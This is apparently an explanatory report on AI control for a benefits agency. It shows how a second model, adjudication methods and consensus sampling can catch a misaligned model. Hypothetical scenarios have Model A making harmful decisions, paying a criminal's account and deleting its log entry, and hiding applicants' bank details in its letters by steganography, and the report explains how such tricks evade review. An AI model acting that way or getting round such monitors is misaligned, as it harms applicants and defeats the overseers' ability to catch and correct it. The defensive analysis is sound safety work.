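Suppose A and B disagree on 4% of files because of an unclear rule, a borderline case or an ordinary mistake. A also acts harmfully on ten files a day, and B disagrees with it on eight of those. Each day, the program flags about 400 ordinary disagreements and eight harmful decisions, so about 2% of the flagged files involve a harmful decision.

Settling them all would take ten or eleven caseworkers, each reviewing 40 files a day. If the agency only has enough staff to review 100 of them, picked at random, the caseworkers will find about two harmful decisions a day, 20 times as many as they would find in 100 files picked at random from all 10,000. But if A's decision goes out whenever nobody reviews the file, about eight of the ten harmful decisions still stand.

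Now suppose B disagrees on only two of the ten, perhaps because it shares most of A's fault.

| | B disagrees on 8 of 10 | B disagrees on 2 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Files flagged each day | 408 | 402 |
| Share of flagged files that are harmful | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Harmful decisions found each day | 2 | 0.5 |
| Harmful decisions left standing each day | 8 | 9.5 |
| Days needed to find ten | 5 | 20 |

The two cases produce almost the same number of alarms, 408 and 402. The number of honest differences would vary by about 20 from day to day, so the agency can't tell from the count which Model B it has. It can find out only by testing B on files where it already knows that A's decision was harmful.

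Reducing the honest differences would help more than a modest increase in staff. If clearer rules cut these differences from 4% of files to 1%, the program would flag about 108 files a day, and the same caseworkers would find more than seven of the eight harmful decisions in the flagged files. To find as many under the current rules, they would have to settle nearly 380 files a day. But the agency shouldn't reduce disagreement by training B on A's past decisions, because B could learn A's fault, and the drop in flagged files would then look like an improvement.

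If caseworkers choose flagged files at random, B doesn't need to read every application. A random 2,450 files a day would produce about 100 alarms, and settling them all would still reveal two harmful decisions a day, at a quarter of the computing cost. Comparing every file is worth the extra money if the agency uses the results in another way, such as reading the disputes with the most serious consequences first, counting disagreements by district to look for a slight bias, or holding back every disputed decision until someone has read it. But with staff for only 100 files a day, holding back every disputed decision would add about 308 files to the backlog each day.

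### Recurring faults and single acts

Random review works reasonably well against a fault that keeps recurring. With the better Model B, caseworkers have about a 90% chance of finding at least one harmful decision on any given day. After five days they have seen about ten, which may be enough to notice that each file lacked a document. By then Model A has made 50 harmful decisions and about 40 still stand, but the agency can search its records for similar refusals and reverse them. With the worse Model B, finding ten examples takes 20 days, and by then about 190 harmful decisions stand.

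These examples help only if the caseworkers look at them together, since each one alone looks like an ordinary mistake. The agency should record the type of mistake and the features of each file, and have somebody look for patterns every week.

Random review gives much less protection against a single decisive act, such as a large payment to a criminal's account. With the better Model B, the program has an 80% chance of flagging the payment, but a caseworker then has only about a one in four chance of reading the file. The overall chance of catching the payment is therefore about 20%, or 5% with the worse Model B. Both figures assume that the caseworker reads the file before the money leaves and recognises what is wrong. If such an act happened once a year, at most one alarm in about 146,000 would concern it, and a caseworker used to alarms caused by ordinary differences between the models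 could easily let it through.

The agency can improve these odds by treating its most dangerous decisions separately. Suppose 50 payments a day are large enough to cause serious harm and hard to recover. If A and B differ on 4% of them without either being misaligned, the program raises two alarms a day. The agency can stop both payments until an experienced caseworker has investigated them. The chance that a harmful payment is investigated is then 80% with the better Model B but still only 20% with the worse one, because the caseworker sees only the payments that B disputes.

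## Settling a disagreement between models

Flagging a disagreement between two models is useful only if the agency then determines which one is right. Suppose the comparison program stops a large payment because A approved it and B did not. The agency then knows only that one of the models is wrong. If it releases the payment whenever nobody has time to investigate, it gains nothing from B. If it cancels every disputed payment, B can deny people money just by disagreeing with A.

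Adjudication has to answer two separate questions: which decision is right for this file, and whether one of the models is misaligned. If A refuses a file because a document is missing, and the applicant turns out to be ineligible for some other reason, A's decision was right but still came from the tendency that worries the agency. A may also misread a handwritten date and wrongly refuse someone, which is a mistake but not misalignment. The agency can often settle a single file within a day, but it usually needs many settled files to judge a model.

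The strongest ways to settle a disagreement over a file use evidence that doesn't come from the models. A caseworker has to settle any disagreement the other methods don't resolve.

| Method | What it needs | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check that someone can run or observe | A fact to look up or test | Little, once the check exists | Anything the check doesn't cover |
| A written rule | A clear rule that covers the case | Very little | Cases that nobody foresaw |
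| Debate before a judge | A judge who can verify the arguments | Extra model calls and the judge's time | Points that neither model raises |
| A majority of further models | Models without the same fault | One reading of the file per model | Faults that most of the models share |
| Human review | Time, expertise and access to the evidence | The most: one caseworker for every 40 files a day | Errors that also look right to people |

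### Checks that someone can run or observe

If A refuses an application because a payslip is missing and B approves it, searching the agency's records will show whether the payslip is there, regardless of how confident either model was.

In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) describe a testbed where running a program settles the matter in a similar way. They had AI models translate 216 pieces of code from Oracle's database system to another, PostgreSQL. They also ran the originals on a real Oracle database to compare what each version printed and which errors it raised. In the later of two full runs, the translation system accepted 114 of its own translations, but 25 of these were wrong or impossible to verify. One of the 25 reported that two collections of data were different when Oracle reported them as equal.

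The team found its first silent error of this kind when it tried a second model to save money and the two models disagreed on one piece of code. The team read both translations and saw that the first model was wrong. This single case doesn't show how often a second model would expose such errors.

Grynets and colleagues let an AI judge help explain a failure, but never let it overrule the result of running the code. They had good reason, because one of their judges changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when given them again, even with its randomness setting at zero. Using a judge wasn't especially cheap either. In a separate experiment, having a model judge 1,802 translated files cost about $3, while translating them cost only $1.20. A full run of the 216 pieces cost $3 to $4.

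A badly designed check can give bad answers high scores. At one point, an empty translation scored better than the real ones on every headline measure the team had published. Oracle itself printed nothing for 11 of the first 20 pieces of code, and one measure counted two empty outputs as a perfect match. The agency should therefore test each check on an answer it knows to be wrong. For example, if it judged A's refusals by how few applicants appealed, A would score well by not mentioning the right to appeal in its letters.

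### Written rules

If models disagree about whether two people who share a flat count as a couple, the eligibility rules may settle it, though no database will. Someone has to read the rule itself, because a model's account of it may be wrong. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models and found that only about half of the legal provisions the models cited in written answers were correct. The others were the wrong provisions or did not exist.

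The agency can also set a rule for which answer to use when models disagree. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) compares four ways to combine the labels that AI judges give to points in legal answers. The best used the majority's label unless any judge labeled a point "red", in which case it used red. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked whether outputs were valid. Rejecting an output when at least four models called it invalid, instead of requiring a simple majority, cut the largest error across six sets of outputs from 14.8% to 2.8%.

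The four-vote veto worked because the models approved too often, and it would have made the results worse if they had rejected too often. Such a rule also determines what the agency will do without establishing which model was right, so the agency shouldn't count the result as a win or loss for either model.

### Models that argue before a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker model judges. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. At the agency, each model could defend its decision by citing passages in the file and then reply to the other model. A caseworker would then choose between the two decisions.

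Debate has helped human judges in two recent experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they read and questioned two AI debaters. When a single AI adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The adviser did the most damage when it argued for the wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one; only 49.3% of those judgements stayed right. A caseworker who reads A's explanation without B's objection faces the same risk.

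*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no gain. Guessing between the two answers would have been right half the time, so 57.6% is a weak basis for a decision about somebody's income.

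Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges told to imitate particular kinds of people, which reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the mixed results. In its experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In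 the other two it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. This explanation is tentative because it is based on only five pairings.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. The agency could therefore ask B for one written objection to A's decision and skip the replies. It should also let each model defend the decision it made, because models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, according to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025).

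In all three experiments that measured judges' accuracy, the debaters were copies of the same model, so neither was generally the better arguer. If A is more persuasive than B, A might win disputes in which it is wrong. The experiments also did not include a debater with a hidden aim. The caseworker should therefore use the arguments to find things to check in the file, rather than siding with the more persuasive model.

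### A majority of further models

The agency could also send a disputed file to several more models and accept the most common answer, but this can be less accurate than using the best single model. On the Colombian law test's 305 multiple-choice questions, the majority of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. When models answered a question wrongly, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option.

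Part of the problem was that weak models' votes counted as much as those of strong models, and the weakest was right on only 57.7% of the questions. But choosing only strong models may not help much. *SLMJury* (2026) reports on every panel of three from the five best judges in a test of small models. The best panel scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge. The nine judges that Kohli tested did little better as a panel.

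At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, but each question had four options, so at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues are therefore too generous in concluding that the models collectively know the answers but that voting fails to recover them. The 98.4% figure would help the agency only if the agency could tell which model was right, and Chen's routers mostly failed to do that.

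If the agency does take a vote, it should collect the answers separately, because discussion adds little and can lower accuracy. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, groups of people who had read a debate were no more accurate after discussing it (62.2%) than before (63.0%). When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In *SLMJury*, every panel that debated did worse than its strongest member did alone.

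### The lone dissenter

Suppose the agency adds Model C, which shares A's tendency to refuse incomplete files. When B approves one of these files, A and C outvote it. The majority rule then overrides the only sound model in the cases the agency bought it to handle.

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a lone dissenter is right. Three models from different developers answered 1,754 questions and debated them for two rounds. After the debate, they were split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those, or 25.5%. The share ranged from 14% on one set of questions to 47% on another.

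Always siding with the dissenter would have cost 19 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers also tried two ways of deciding when to overturn the majority:

| Method | Majorities rightly overturned | Majorities wrongly overturned | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| A small statistical program looks for signs that the dissenter is right | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

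The statistical program used signs such as how much support each side's reasoning had received and whether the dissenter had introduced new arguments. It must be trained on past disputes with known answers. The researchers also chose its settings using the same questions they tested it on, which may have made the result look better than it should.

An AI arbiter can do better than picking the most common answer. In *RTLC* (2026), a model compared several of its own answers to the same question. It overrode the most common answer on 24 items and was right on 18 of them. But 24 items is a small sample, and the arbiter was choosing among answers from one model rather than from different models.

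Dissenters can also change their answers when they see what the others think. In panels of three copies of one model, Carro and colleagues found that 25.8% of outvoted judges with the right answer abandoned it during discussion, while 17.7% of those with the wrong answer corrected it. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, the pattern reversed: 11.1% abandoned the right answer and 27.8% corrected a wrong one. This is another reason not to show B what A decided.

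A dissenting model's average success rate can hide the cases in which its dissent matters most. Suppose caseworkers settle 300 files on which A and C outvoted B, and find that B was right on only 78 (26%). The majority could still be wrong on nearly all the files in this group that lack a document, for example if there are 20 such files and B was right on 18.

It is therefore best to treat a lone dissent as a reason to look for evidence outside the models. If a person had checked all 686 splits and always found the right answer, roughly one check in four would have corrected a mistake. If the agency can't check every dissent, it can check all those on decisions that would be hard to reverse and a random sample of the rest.

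### Showing the disagreement to a person

Some researchers would rather show a disagreement to the person who has to decide than resolve it beforehand. Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2026), in *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY*, propose this for medical diagnosis. In their demonstration, more than 30 language models read the same description of a patient and suggested diagnoses. A program then sorted the suggestions by how many models made them:

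- primary, from at least 30% of the models
- alternative, from 10% to 29%
- minority, from fewer than 10%

Karolinska Institutet's *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026) proposes a display that first shows only the consensus and how uncertain it is, to avoid overloading the clinician. The clinician can then open the other suggestions. The clinician can also see which models made each suggestion and where they came from.

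Nobody has tested whether this helps clinicians make better decisions. The demonstration used 12 invented cases, and Abtahi and colleagues warn that its figures do not measure diagnostic accuracy. Agreement among the models ranged from 48% to 95%, but strong agreement did not guarantee a sensible answer. For a case built around Wilson's disease, a rare disorder of copper metabolism, the published results list post-traumatic stress disorder as the primary diagnosis, with 90% agreement.

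Information about a model's origin could mislead clinicians too. In one case, European models mentioned familial Mediterranean fever less often than American models, though one might have expected the reverse. Abtahi also argues that a model trained on deliberately corrupted data would stand out by disagreeing with the others, but the demonstration included no such model. Karolinska Institutet lists the studies that remain to be done, including trials comparing clinicians who use MEDLEY with clinicians who use one model or none.

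If most of the models shared a fault, the agency's display would present their answer as a confident consensus and hide the one sound model's answer until somebody opened it. On disputed files, caseworkers should see both decisions and both sets of reasons from the start, without the models' names, so that they don't simply side with the model they usually trust. They also need the original documents, since A and B may both have overlooked something.

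A caseworker's own confidence can help show which files need a second look. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, people who had read a debate were right in 61.3% of all their judgements, and in 74.0% of those they rated at least 75 out of 100 for confidence. The agency could send the less confident decisions to a second caseworker. That would improve accuracy only if the second caseworker decided without seeing the first one's answer, and it would take time away from other disputes.

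### While the case is undecided

The agency has to decide in advance what happens to a disputed file until somebody settles it. If A's decision takes effect in the meantime, it stands in every dispute that nobody gets around to reviewing. If neither decision takes effect, the applicant goes without money, which is much the same as a refusal for someone who can't pay this month's rent.

The choice depends on which mistake the agency could undo. Holding a large payment to a new bank account for two days does little harm, but the agency may never recover the money once it is sent. For a disputed refusal, the agency can make a small emergency payment while the applicant waits. If that payment is $100 and half of these applicants turn out to be ineligible, the agency would lose at most $50 per disputed file on average, and every eligible applicant would have some money in the meantime. The agency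 should also set a deadline after which a senior caseworker must decide, because otherwise the hardest files will wait longest.

Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot stop or wait for a person to decide. Their designers have to choose the safer action beforehand and provide a backup that can carry it out without either of the models that disagree.

Blocking work can also hide faults. In the code-translation testbed, 41 of the 216 pieces were blocked at first because something they depended on had apparently failed. One procedure raised the same error as its Oracle original, but the testbed counted this as a failure and blocked five other pieces. After the team fixed problems like this, only 9 pieces were still blocked. The number of known translation defects rose from 43 to 56, partly because the system could now attempt the unblocked pieces.

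An undecided file needs its own label in the records. Grynets and colleagues' system once recorded a network outage as 109 failed translations, and they now mark such cases "inconclusive". If the agency counted every undecided file against A, a shortage of caseworkers would look like a fault in A.

### From settled cases to a judgement about a model

For each settled dispute, the agency should record the type of file, each model's decision and reasons, how the agency settled the dispute, and who gained from the wrong decision. It should also record the exact version of each model, including the one that actually answered, because a service that passes requests to several models may substitute another without notice. Some disputes will end with both decisions wrong or both defensible, so the record should allow for those outcomes.

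Suppose the agency has settled 1,000 disputes in which exactly one model was wrong:

| Type of file | Disputes | A wrong | B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document is missing | 120 | 114 | 6 |
| Joint application | 300 | 138 | 162 |
| Everything else | 580 | 268 | 312 |
| Total | 1,000 | 520 | 480 |

A is wrong in 95% of the disputes over a missing document and in fewer than half of the others, although the models look about equally reliable in total. Even if one model had been wrong in far more disputes overall, that would not have been good evidence of misalignment, because the model could just be less accurate.

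The agency should next check whether a model's mistakes favour one interest. Careless mistakes should sometimes help a given party and sometimes hurt it. Suppose A made 20 mistakes on files from one politician's home district, and 18 of them favoured the applicant. If mistakes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this lopsided in the applicants' favour would occur about once in 5,000 times. However, an agency that searches enough groups will find odd patterns by chance. Among 200 districts, about ten would show a split that chance produces only one time in 20. The agency should therefore treat the pattern as grounds for suspicion and test it on new files.

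The agency can test A directly by changing only the suspicious detail, as Lynch and colleagues did with their judges. To test the effect of missing documents, it could take 100 complete files, copy each one without a payslip that the agency already holds, and mix both versions into A's ordinary work on different days, with the resulting letters and payments switched off. If A approves 90 of the complete files but only 30 of the copies, the missing payslip is causing refusals. The agency should repeat the test, because a model's answers vary. Grynets and colleagues disregarded an apparent improvement of 18.7 percentage points because identical runs had differed by as much as 20.3 points. Giving B the same files would show whether it has a milder form of the fault.

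Before blaming A, the agency has to rule out faults in its own arrangements. A may never have had access to the records that held the payslip, for example. Grynets and colleagues read 61 translations marked as failures and found real defects in only 27. In 14 cases the translation had correctly raised the same error as the original, and most of the rest were marked as failures because of invalid test inputs or limits of the testbed. If A can see the payslip, has a clear instruction not to refuse the application for lack of it, and still refuses on that ground, the agency has good evidence of misalignment, even if it can't explain how training produced the tendency.

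A serious fault may appear only once, leaving no pattern to find. The agency then has to investigate the case much as it would a suspected fraud, by keeping the logs, reconstructing what A had read and running A again on the same inputs. Some acts are hard to explain as ordinary mistakes. If A sent money to an account that appears nowhere in the file and then deleted the entry from its log, the agency should suspend A's access to payments without waiting to learn why A did this.

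Once the agency concludes that A has a harmful tendency, it also has to search the undisputed files for the same mistake, since B may have made it too. The record of disputes shows what kind of file to search for, but it doesn't contain the cases where both models made the mistake.

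## Answering only where the models overlap

Adjudication works only if somebody can tell a harmful answer from a harmless one, which is sometimes impossible. Suppose Model A writes a decision letter and hides the applicant's bank details in its choice of words, so that an accomplice with a secret key can read them. The letter is polite and correct, and a caseworker who compared it with Model B's would see only ordinary differences in phrasing.

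Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a way to limit this kind of harm without identifying the model at fault. They cite proofs that some forms of steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking output, are undetectable to anyone who sees only the output. Security flaws planted in a long program can be just as hard to find. Their method, consensus sampling, therefore uses each model's probability of producing the output.

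### What probabilities can expose

Suppose there are a million acceptable ways to word a letter, and an honest Model B is equally likely to write any of them. Only ten encode the bank details, and Model A picks one of those ten at random. Each of the ten has a probability of 10% under A and 0.0001% under B, so although the letter looks normal, A was 100,000 times as likely as B to write it.

The important comparison is between A's probability and the other models'. Looking only at B's probability, as Gorbett and Jana did to find wrong answers, wouldn't help here, because B assigns the same probability to all million letters.

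### The algorithm

The agency needs a number of models, *k*. It also chooses *s*, the number of them it is willing to assume are sound, and *R*, the largest number of attempts it will allow. For each letter, a program then does the following:

1. It picks one of the *k* models at random and has that model write a complete draft.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the *k* models would have written exactly this draft.
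3. It divides the average of the *s* smallest probabilities by the average of all *k*, and releases the draft with a probability equal to that ratio.
4. If it rejects the draft, it starts again with a new random pick. After *R* rejections it abstains.

Take three models, two of them sound, and three possible outputs: *a* and *b*, which are harmless, and *u*, which is harmful.

| Output | Model B | Model C | Model A | Average of two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of release once drafted |
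|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 75% |
| *b* | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 75% |
| *u* | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.27 | 0% |

A round drafts *a* 40% of the time and releases it in three-quarters of those cases, so the chance of releasing *a* in one round is 30%. The chance is 25% for *b* and zero for *u*. Each round therefore has a 55% chance of releasing an answer, so the program has a 45% chance of having no answer after one round and about a 2% chance after five. An agency that picked a model at random would send *u* 27% of the time.

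The choice of *s* matters a great deal:

| Value of *s* | Chance of releasing *u* in one round | No answer after one round | No answer after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 80% | 33% |
| 2 | 0% | 45% | 2% |
| 3 | 27% | 0% | 0% |

When *s* is 1, any single model can block a draft by giving it a low probability. If A always produced *u*, the program would never answer. When *s* is 2, the program would answer about 95% of the time within five rounds in that case. When *s* is 3, the program releases every draft, so the agency has no protection.

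### The guarantee and why it holds

A model's risk is the probability that it produces something harmful in response to a given prompt. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of consensus sampling is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. If two sound models each have a risk of one in a million and the agency allows five rounds (*R* = 5), the risk is at most five in a million, whatever A does.

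The proof starts with the chance of releasing a particular output in one round. This is the chance of drafting it, which is the average of all *k* probabilities, multiplied by the ratio in step 3. The average of all *k* cancels out, leaving the average of the *s* smallest probabilities. That can't exceed the average for any group of *s* models, including the *s* safest. Adding this up over every harmful output shows that the chance of releasing something harmful in one round is at most the average risk of the *s* safest models. There are at most *R* rounds, so the total risk is at most *R* times that average.

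The method works without a definition of "harmful" because the argument holds for any set of outputs, but it does require *s* of the models to be sound. If Model C shared A's fault and gave the same probabilities as A, a program with *s* at 2 would send *u* about two-thirds of the time. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to be more useful against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger) in several models, while one jailbreak often works on many.

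The method also limits how much information a faulty model can hide in a letter. It is mathematically equivalent to having the sound models write *R* drafts and letting the other models influence only which draft, if any, goes out. A choice among these *R* + 1 outcomes can carry at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits. With four rounds, the limit is 2.3 bits, far less than the 67 bits in a 20-digit card number.

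These limits apply to each prompt separately. A model that leaked 2.3 bits in every letter could pass on a card number in 29 letters, and the agency sends 10,000 a day. A risk of five in a million per letter allows up to a 5% chance of a harmful letter each day. The guarantee also doesn't cover harms that don't occur in any single output, such as a slight bias spread over thousands of decisions.

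The method can also lower output quality, because it rejects an output that only one model would have produced, even if that output is the best. Kalai and colleagues accept this because a model that outperforms all the others could also be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the American standards agency NIST adopted and that turned out years later to contain a backdoor.

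### Two small experiments

In the first experiment, three sources produced strings of 64 bits. One safe source chose every bit at random, and the other favoured 1s very slightly. The third, unsafe source hid a message of 1 to 16 bits in secret positions. Consensus sampling suppressed longer messages more strongly, because the safe sources were less likely to produce them by chance. It could do little about a one-bit message, which a random string contains half the time.

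The second experiment used an open image model, Janus-Pro-7B, and 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two sources were ordinary copies of the model. The third source used a secret key to hide a fictitious 20-digit card number in each image, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of its images. With *s* at 2, consensus sampling released none of them.

| Rounds allowed | Prompts with no image, out of 30 | Rate that the theory predicts |
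|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 6.25% |

The predicted rates follow from using the same model for both sound sources, which made them overlap completely and gave each round a 50% chance of releasing an image. Different models would overlap less, so the method would abstain more often. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of harmful images could be as high as 12%, the upper end of the reported 95% interval. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check, and it doesn't show how well the method would work against an attacker who tried to imitate the other models.

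### Why long texts are difficult

The guarantee on risk holds even if the models never agree, but in that case the program always abstains. How often it answers depends on the overlap between the sound models, meaning the total probability they have in common. For two models, this is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. In the example, B and C overlap by 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

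If two of the three models are sound and the overlap is 0.2, the chance of abstaining after *R* rounds is at most 0.9 to the power *R*. To guarantee that it abstains on no more than 1% of letters, the agency would need 44 rounds, which would raise the limit on risk to 44 times the sound models' own risk. If the overlap were one in a million, the agency might need millions of rounds, and the limit would be too high to be useful.

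The idea behind consensus sampling comes from Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), who wanted to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. They trained two models on separate halves of a data set, so that each work could influence only one model, and then favoured outputs to which both models assigned high probability. This overlap shrinks as texts get longer. In a test with images, they rejected only 3.5% of a model's output, and none of 2,000 images from the resulting system copied either of two pictures that the original model had memorised.

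Vyas and colleagues also measured the gap between models in pairs of small language models trained the same way on different text. For the larger pair, the average gap corresponds to an overlap of about 85% on each token. If these overlaps multiplied, the total overlap would be 4% after 20 tokens and almost zero over a 300-token letter. The overlap on real text should shrink less, because one model can give a higher probability to one word and the other model to the next, and these differences offset each other. Still, the loss is large, even though these models had far more in common than two developers' products would.

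Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, tried consensus sampling on text. They made four versions of one small open model and trained them all to identify what a user was asking for and return the answer in a fixed format. They also trained three of them on sound medical advice and one on harmful advice. On its own, the model trained on harmful advice gave harmful advice in 39 of 80 answers. The program allowed up to 20 rounds.

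| | *s* = 1 | *s* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-format answers returned, out of 360 | 326 | 360 |
| Medical answers returned, out of 80 | 2 | 78 |
| Harmful medical answers | 0 | 1 |

The cautious setting worked well for fixed-format answers but almost never produced medical advice, because the harmful model gave the other models' drafts low probabilities, which blocked them. Setting *s* to 3 solved this but required assuming that three of the four models were sound. Those three had trained on identical data and differed only in their random starting points, so models the agency buys will probably overlap less.

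The agency can increase overlap by restricting what the models may write. If each letter consists of paragraphs chosen from a fixed list, two sound models will often choose the same ones, and a model has much less room to hide a message. Kalai and colleagues also suggest having a small, trusted model write the output, using short hints from the larger models.

For a simple approval or refusal, though, consensus sampling has little advantage over a majority vote. Suppose A refuses an incomplete file 95% of the time, while B and C each do so 5% of the time. With *s* = 2 and five rounds, consensus sampling would refuse 8.9% of such files, and a majority vote would refuse 9.3% and never abstain.

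Narang and colleagues propose combining the models' probabilities at each token instead of judging whole drafts, so that a draft isn't rejected over one disputed phrase. When three of their four models had been trained on harmful advice, the simplest version answered every medical question but gave harmful advice in 13 of 80 answers. A version that fell back on the original model wherever the four disagreed reduced this to three. However, the guarantee for whole drafts doesn't apply to this method, because after removing what the models don't share, the program has to scale up the remaining probabilities at every token, and these increases can compound over a long text.

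### Getting probabilities that the agency can trust

The program needs the probability that B would have written a letter that A wrote. If B is an open model running on the agency's own computers, the agency can calculate this by multiplying the probabilities B assigns to the letter's tokens. Commercial services often provide less information. Narang and colleagues could get probabilities for only the five most likely next tokens from GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and up to 20 from Kimi K2.6. If a letter contains a token outside those lists, the agency can't calculate the letter's exact probability.

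Models from different developers may also divide the same sentence into different tokens. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that their token probabilities then cannot be compared directly, so the program must first convert them to a common form, such as probabilities over bytes. An answer's probability is also harder to calculate for models that reason before they answer, because it is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to that answer.

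The guarantee also depends on the reported probabilities being true. Suppose A produces *u* 80% of the time but A's operator reports a probability of zero, while B and C each give *u* a probability of 0.001. The two smallest figures average 0.0005 and all three average 0.00067, so the program would release *u* three out of four times that A drafted it. A dishonest operator could also hide messages by choosing words with a secret key while reporting the ordinary model's probabilities. To rely on the guarantee, the agency has to run the models itself or have somebody other than their developers run them.

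### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often and proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns a draft. For the first *R* rounds it works like consensus sampling, but it also stores each rejected draft with its chance of release. If every round fails, it shortlists the *s* drafts that had the highest chance of release. For each of these, it adds up the *k* − *s* highest probabilities that the models gave the draft, and it returns the draft with the largest sum.

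This change adds a second term to the limit on risk, equal to the chance that all *R* rounds fail multiplied by the chance that the final choice is harmful. The paper treats this term as negligible, which is reasonable only if the models overlap enough for failure to be rare. If they barely overlap, nearly every answer comes from the final choice, which the original guarantee doesn't cover.

In the example with *a*, *b* and *u*, consensus sampling never returns *u*. The new version would return it 27% of the time with one round, the same as picking a model at random, and about 0.6% of the time with five rounds.

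The paper's own tests simulated the faulty models by altering the probabilities of real ones. They recorded whether each answer came from a sound or a faulty model, not whether the answer was harmful. The share of answers from faulty models follows from the published rates:

| Situation | Method | From a sound model | From a faulty model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half the models faulty | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
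| | Reliable version | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Faulty models working together | Consensus sampling | 1.4% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| | Reliable version | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The paper reports these results as a large gain in safety because it counts an abstention as a failure. An agency that can hand unanswered cases to staff would judge the results differently, since the reliable version sends out about twice as many answers from faulty models. But if the agency must have an answer every time, the reliable version is clearly better. It also handled collusion better. When the faulty models worked together, they supplied about a third of the answers it returned, compared with more than nine in ten of those returned by consensus sampling.

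### Where the agency can accept no answer

Abstaining suits work where a missing output does little harm and someone else can supply it. If the program abstains on 2% of the agency's 10,000 letters, about five caseworkers could write the missing ones. At the 72% rate in the simulation, the agency would need about 180 caseworkers. The system would then be safe, but it would write only 28% of the letters and provide no useful redundancy.

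*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* makes the same objection for mathematics, medical diagnosis and programming, where users need an answer to whatever they ask. The objection is stronger when not answering causes the harm, such as when a payment is urgent.

Withdrawing a faulty model makes the problem worse. If the agency removes A, leaving only B and C, the program would release every draft with *s* at 2, and with *s* at 1, a fault in either model could block the other's work. To keep this protection after losing one model, an agency therefore has to start with at least four.

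Consensus sampling doesn't identify the faulty model either, but the agency can record which model wrote each rejected draft and investigate A if the program rejects its drafts far more often than B's or C's. As a fallback that needs no model, staff can prepare a standard letter that states the decision, the reason and the right to appeal.

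## Preparing another model to take over

Staff can write a few missing letters, but if the agency withdraws Model A, it needs another way to decide 10,000 applications a day. Model B needs only partial substitutability, meaning that it can do some of A's work but not necessarily all of it. The agency can't tell from one overall score which work B can take over, because B may be ready for one kind of file and unusable for another.

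### Checking one function at a time

For each kind of file, the agency should ask six questions:

- Is B accurate enough? The agency sets the minimum beforehand, and B can meet it while being worse than A.
- Can B process enough files? If A's developer withdraws A from all its customers, many of them may turn to B in the same week, so the agency needs reserved capacity.
- Can B reach the data and tools that the work requires?
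- Have the agency's lawyers and security staff approved B for that data?
- Do caseworkers know B's habits? They have learned which of A's mistakes to look for, and B will make different ones.
- How long would the switch take?

One missing item is enough to stop B from taking over, however good the other answers are. Suppose the agency gets these results:

| Kind of file | Files a day | Is B accurate enough? | Can B reach the data? | Is B approved? | Who takes over from A |
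|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single applicants | 5,500 | Yes | Yes | Yes | B |
| Renewals | 1,500 | Yes | Yes | Yes | B |
| Self-employed applicants | 1,000 | Yes | No, B can't read tax records | No | Staff |
| Joint applications | 2,000 | No | Yes | Yes | Staff |

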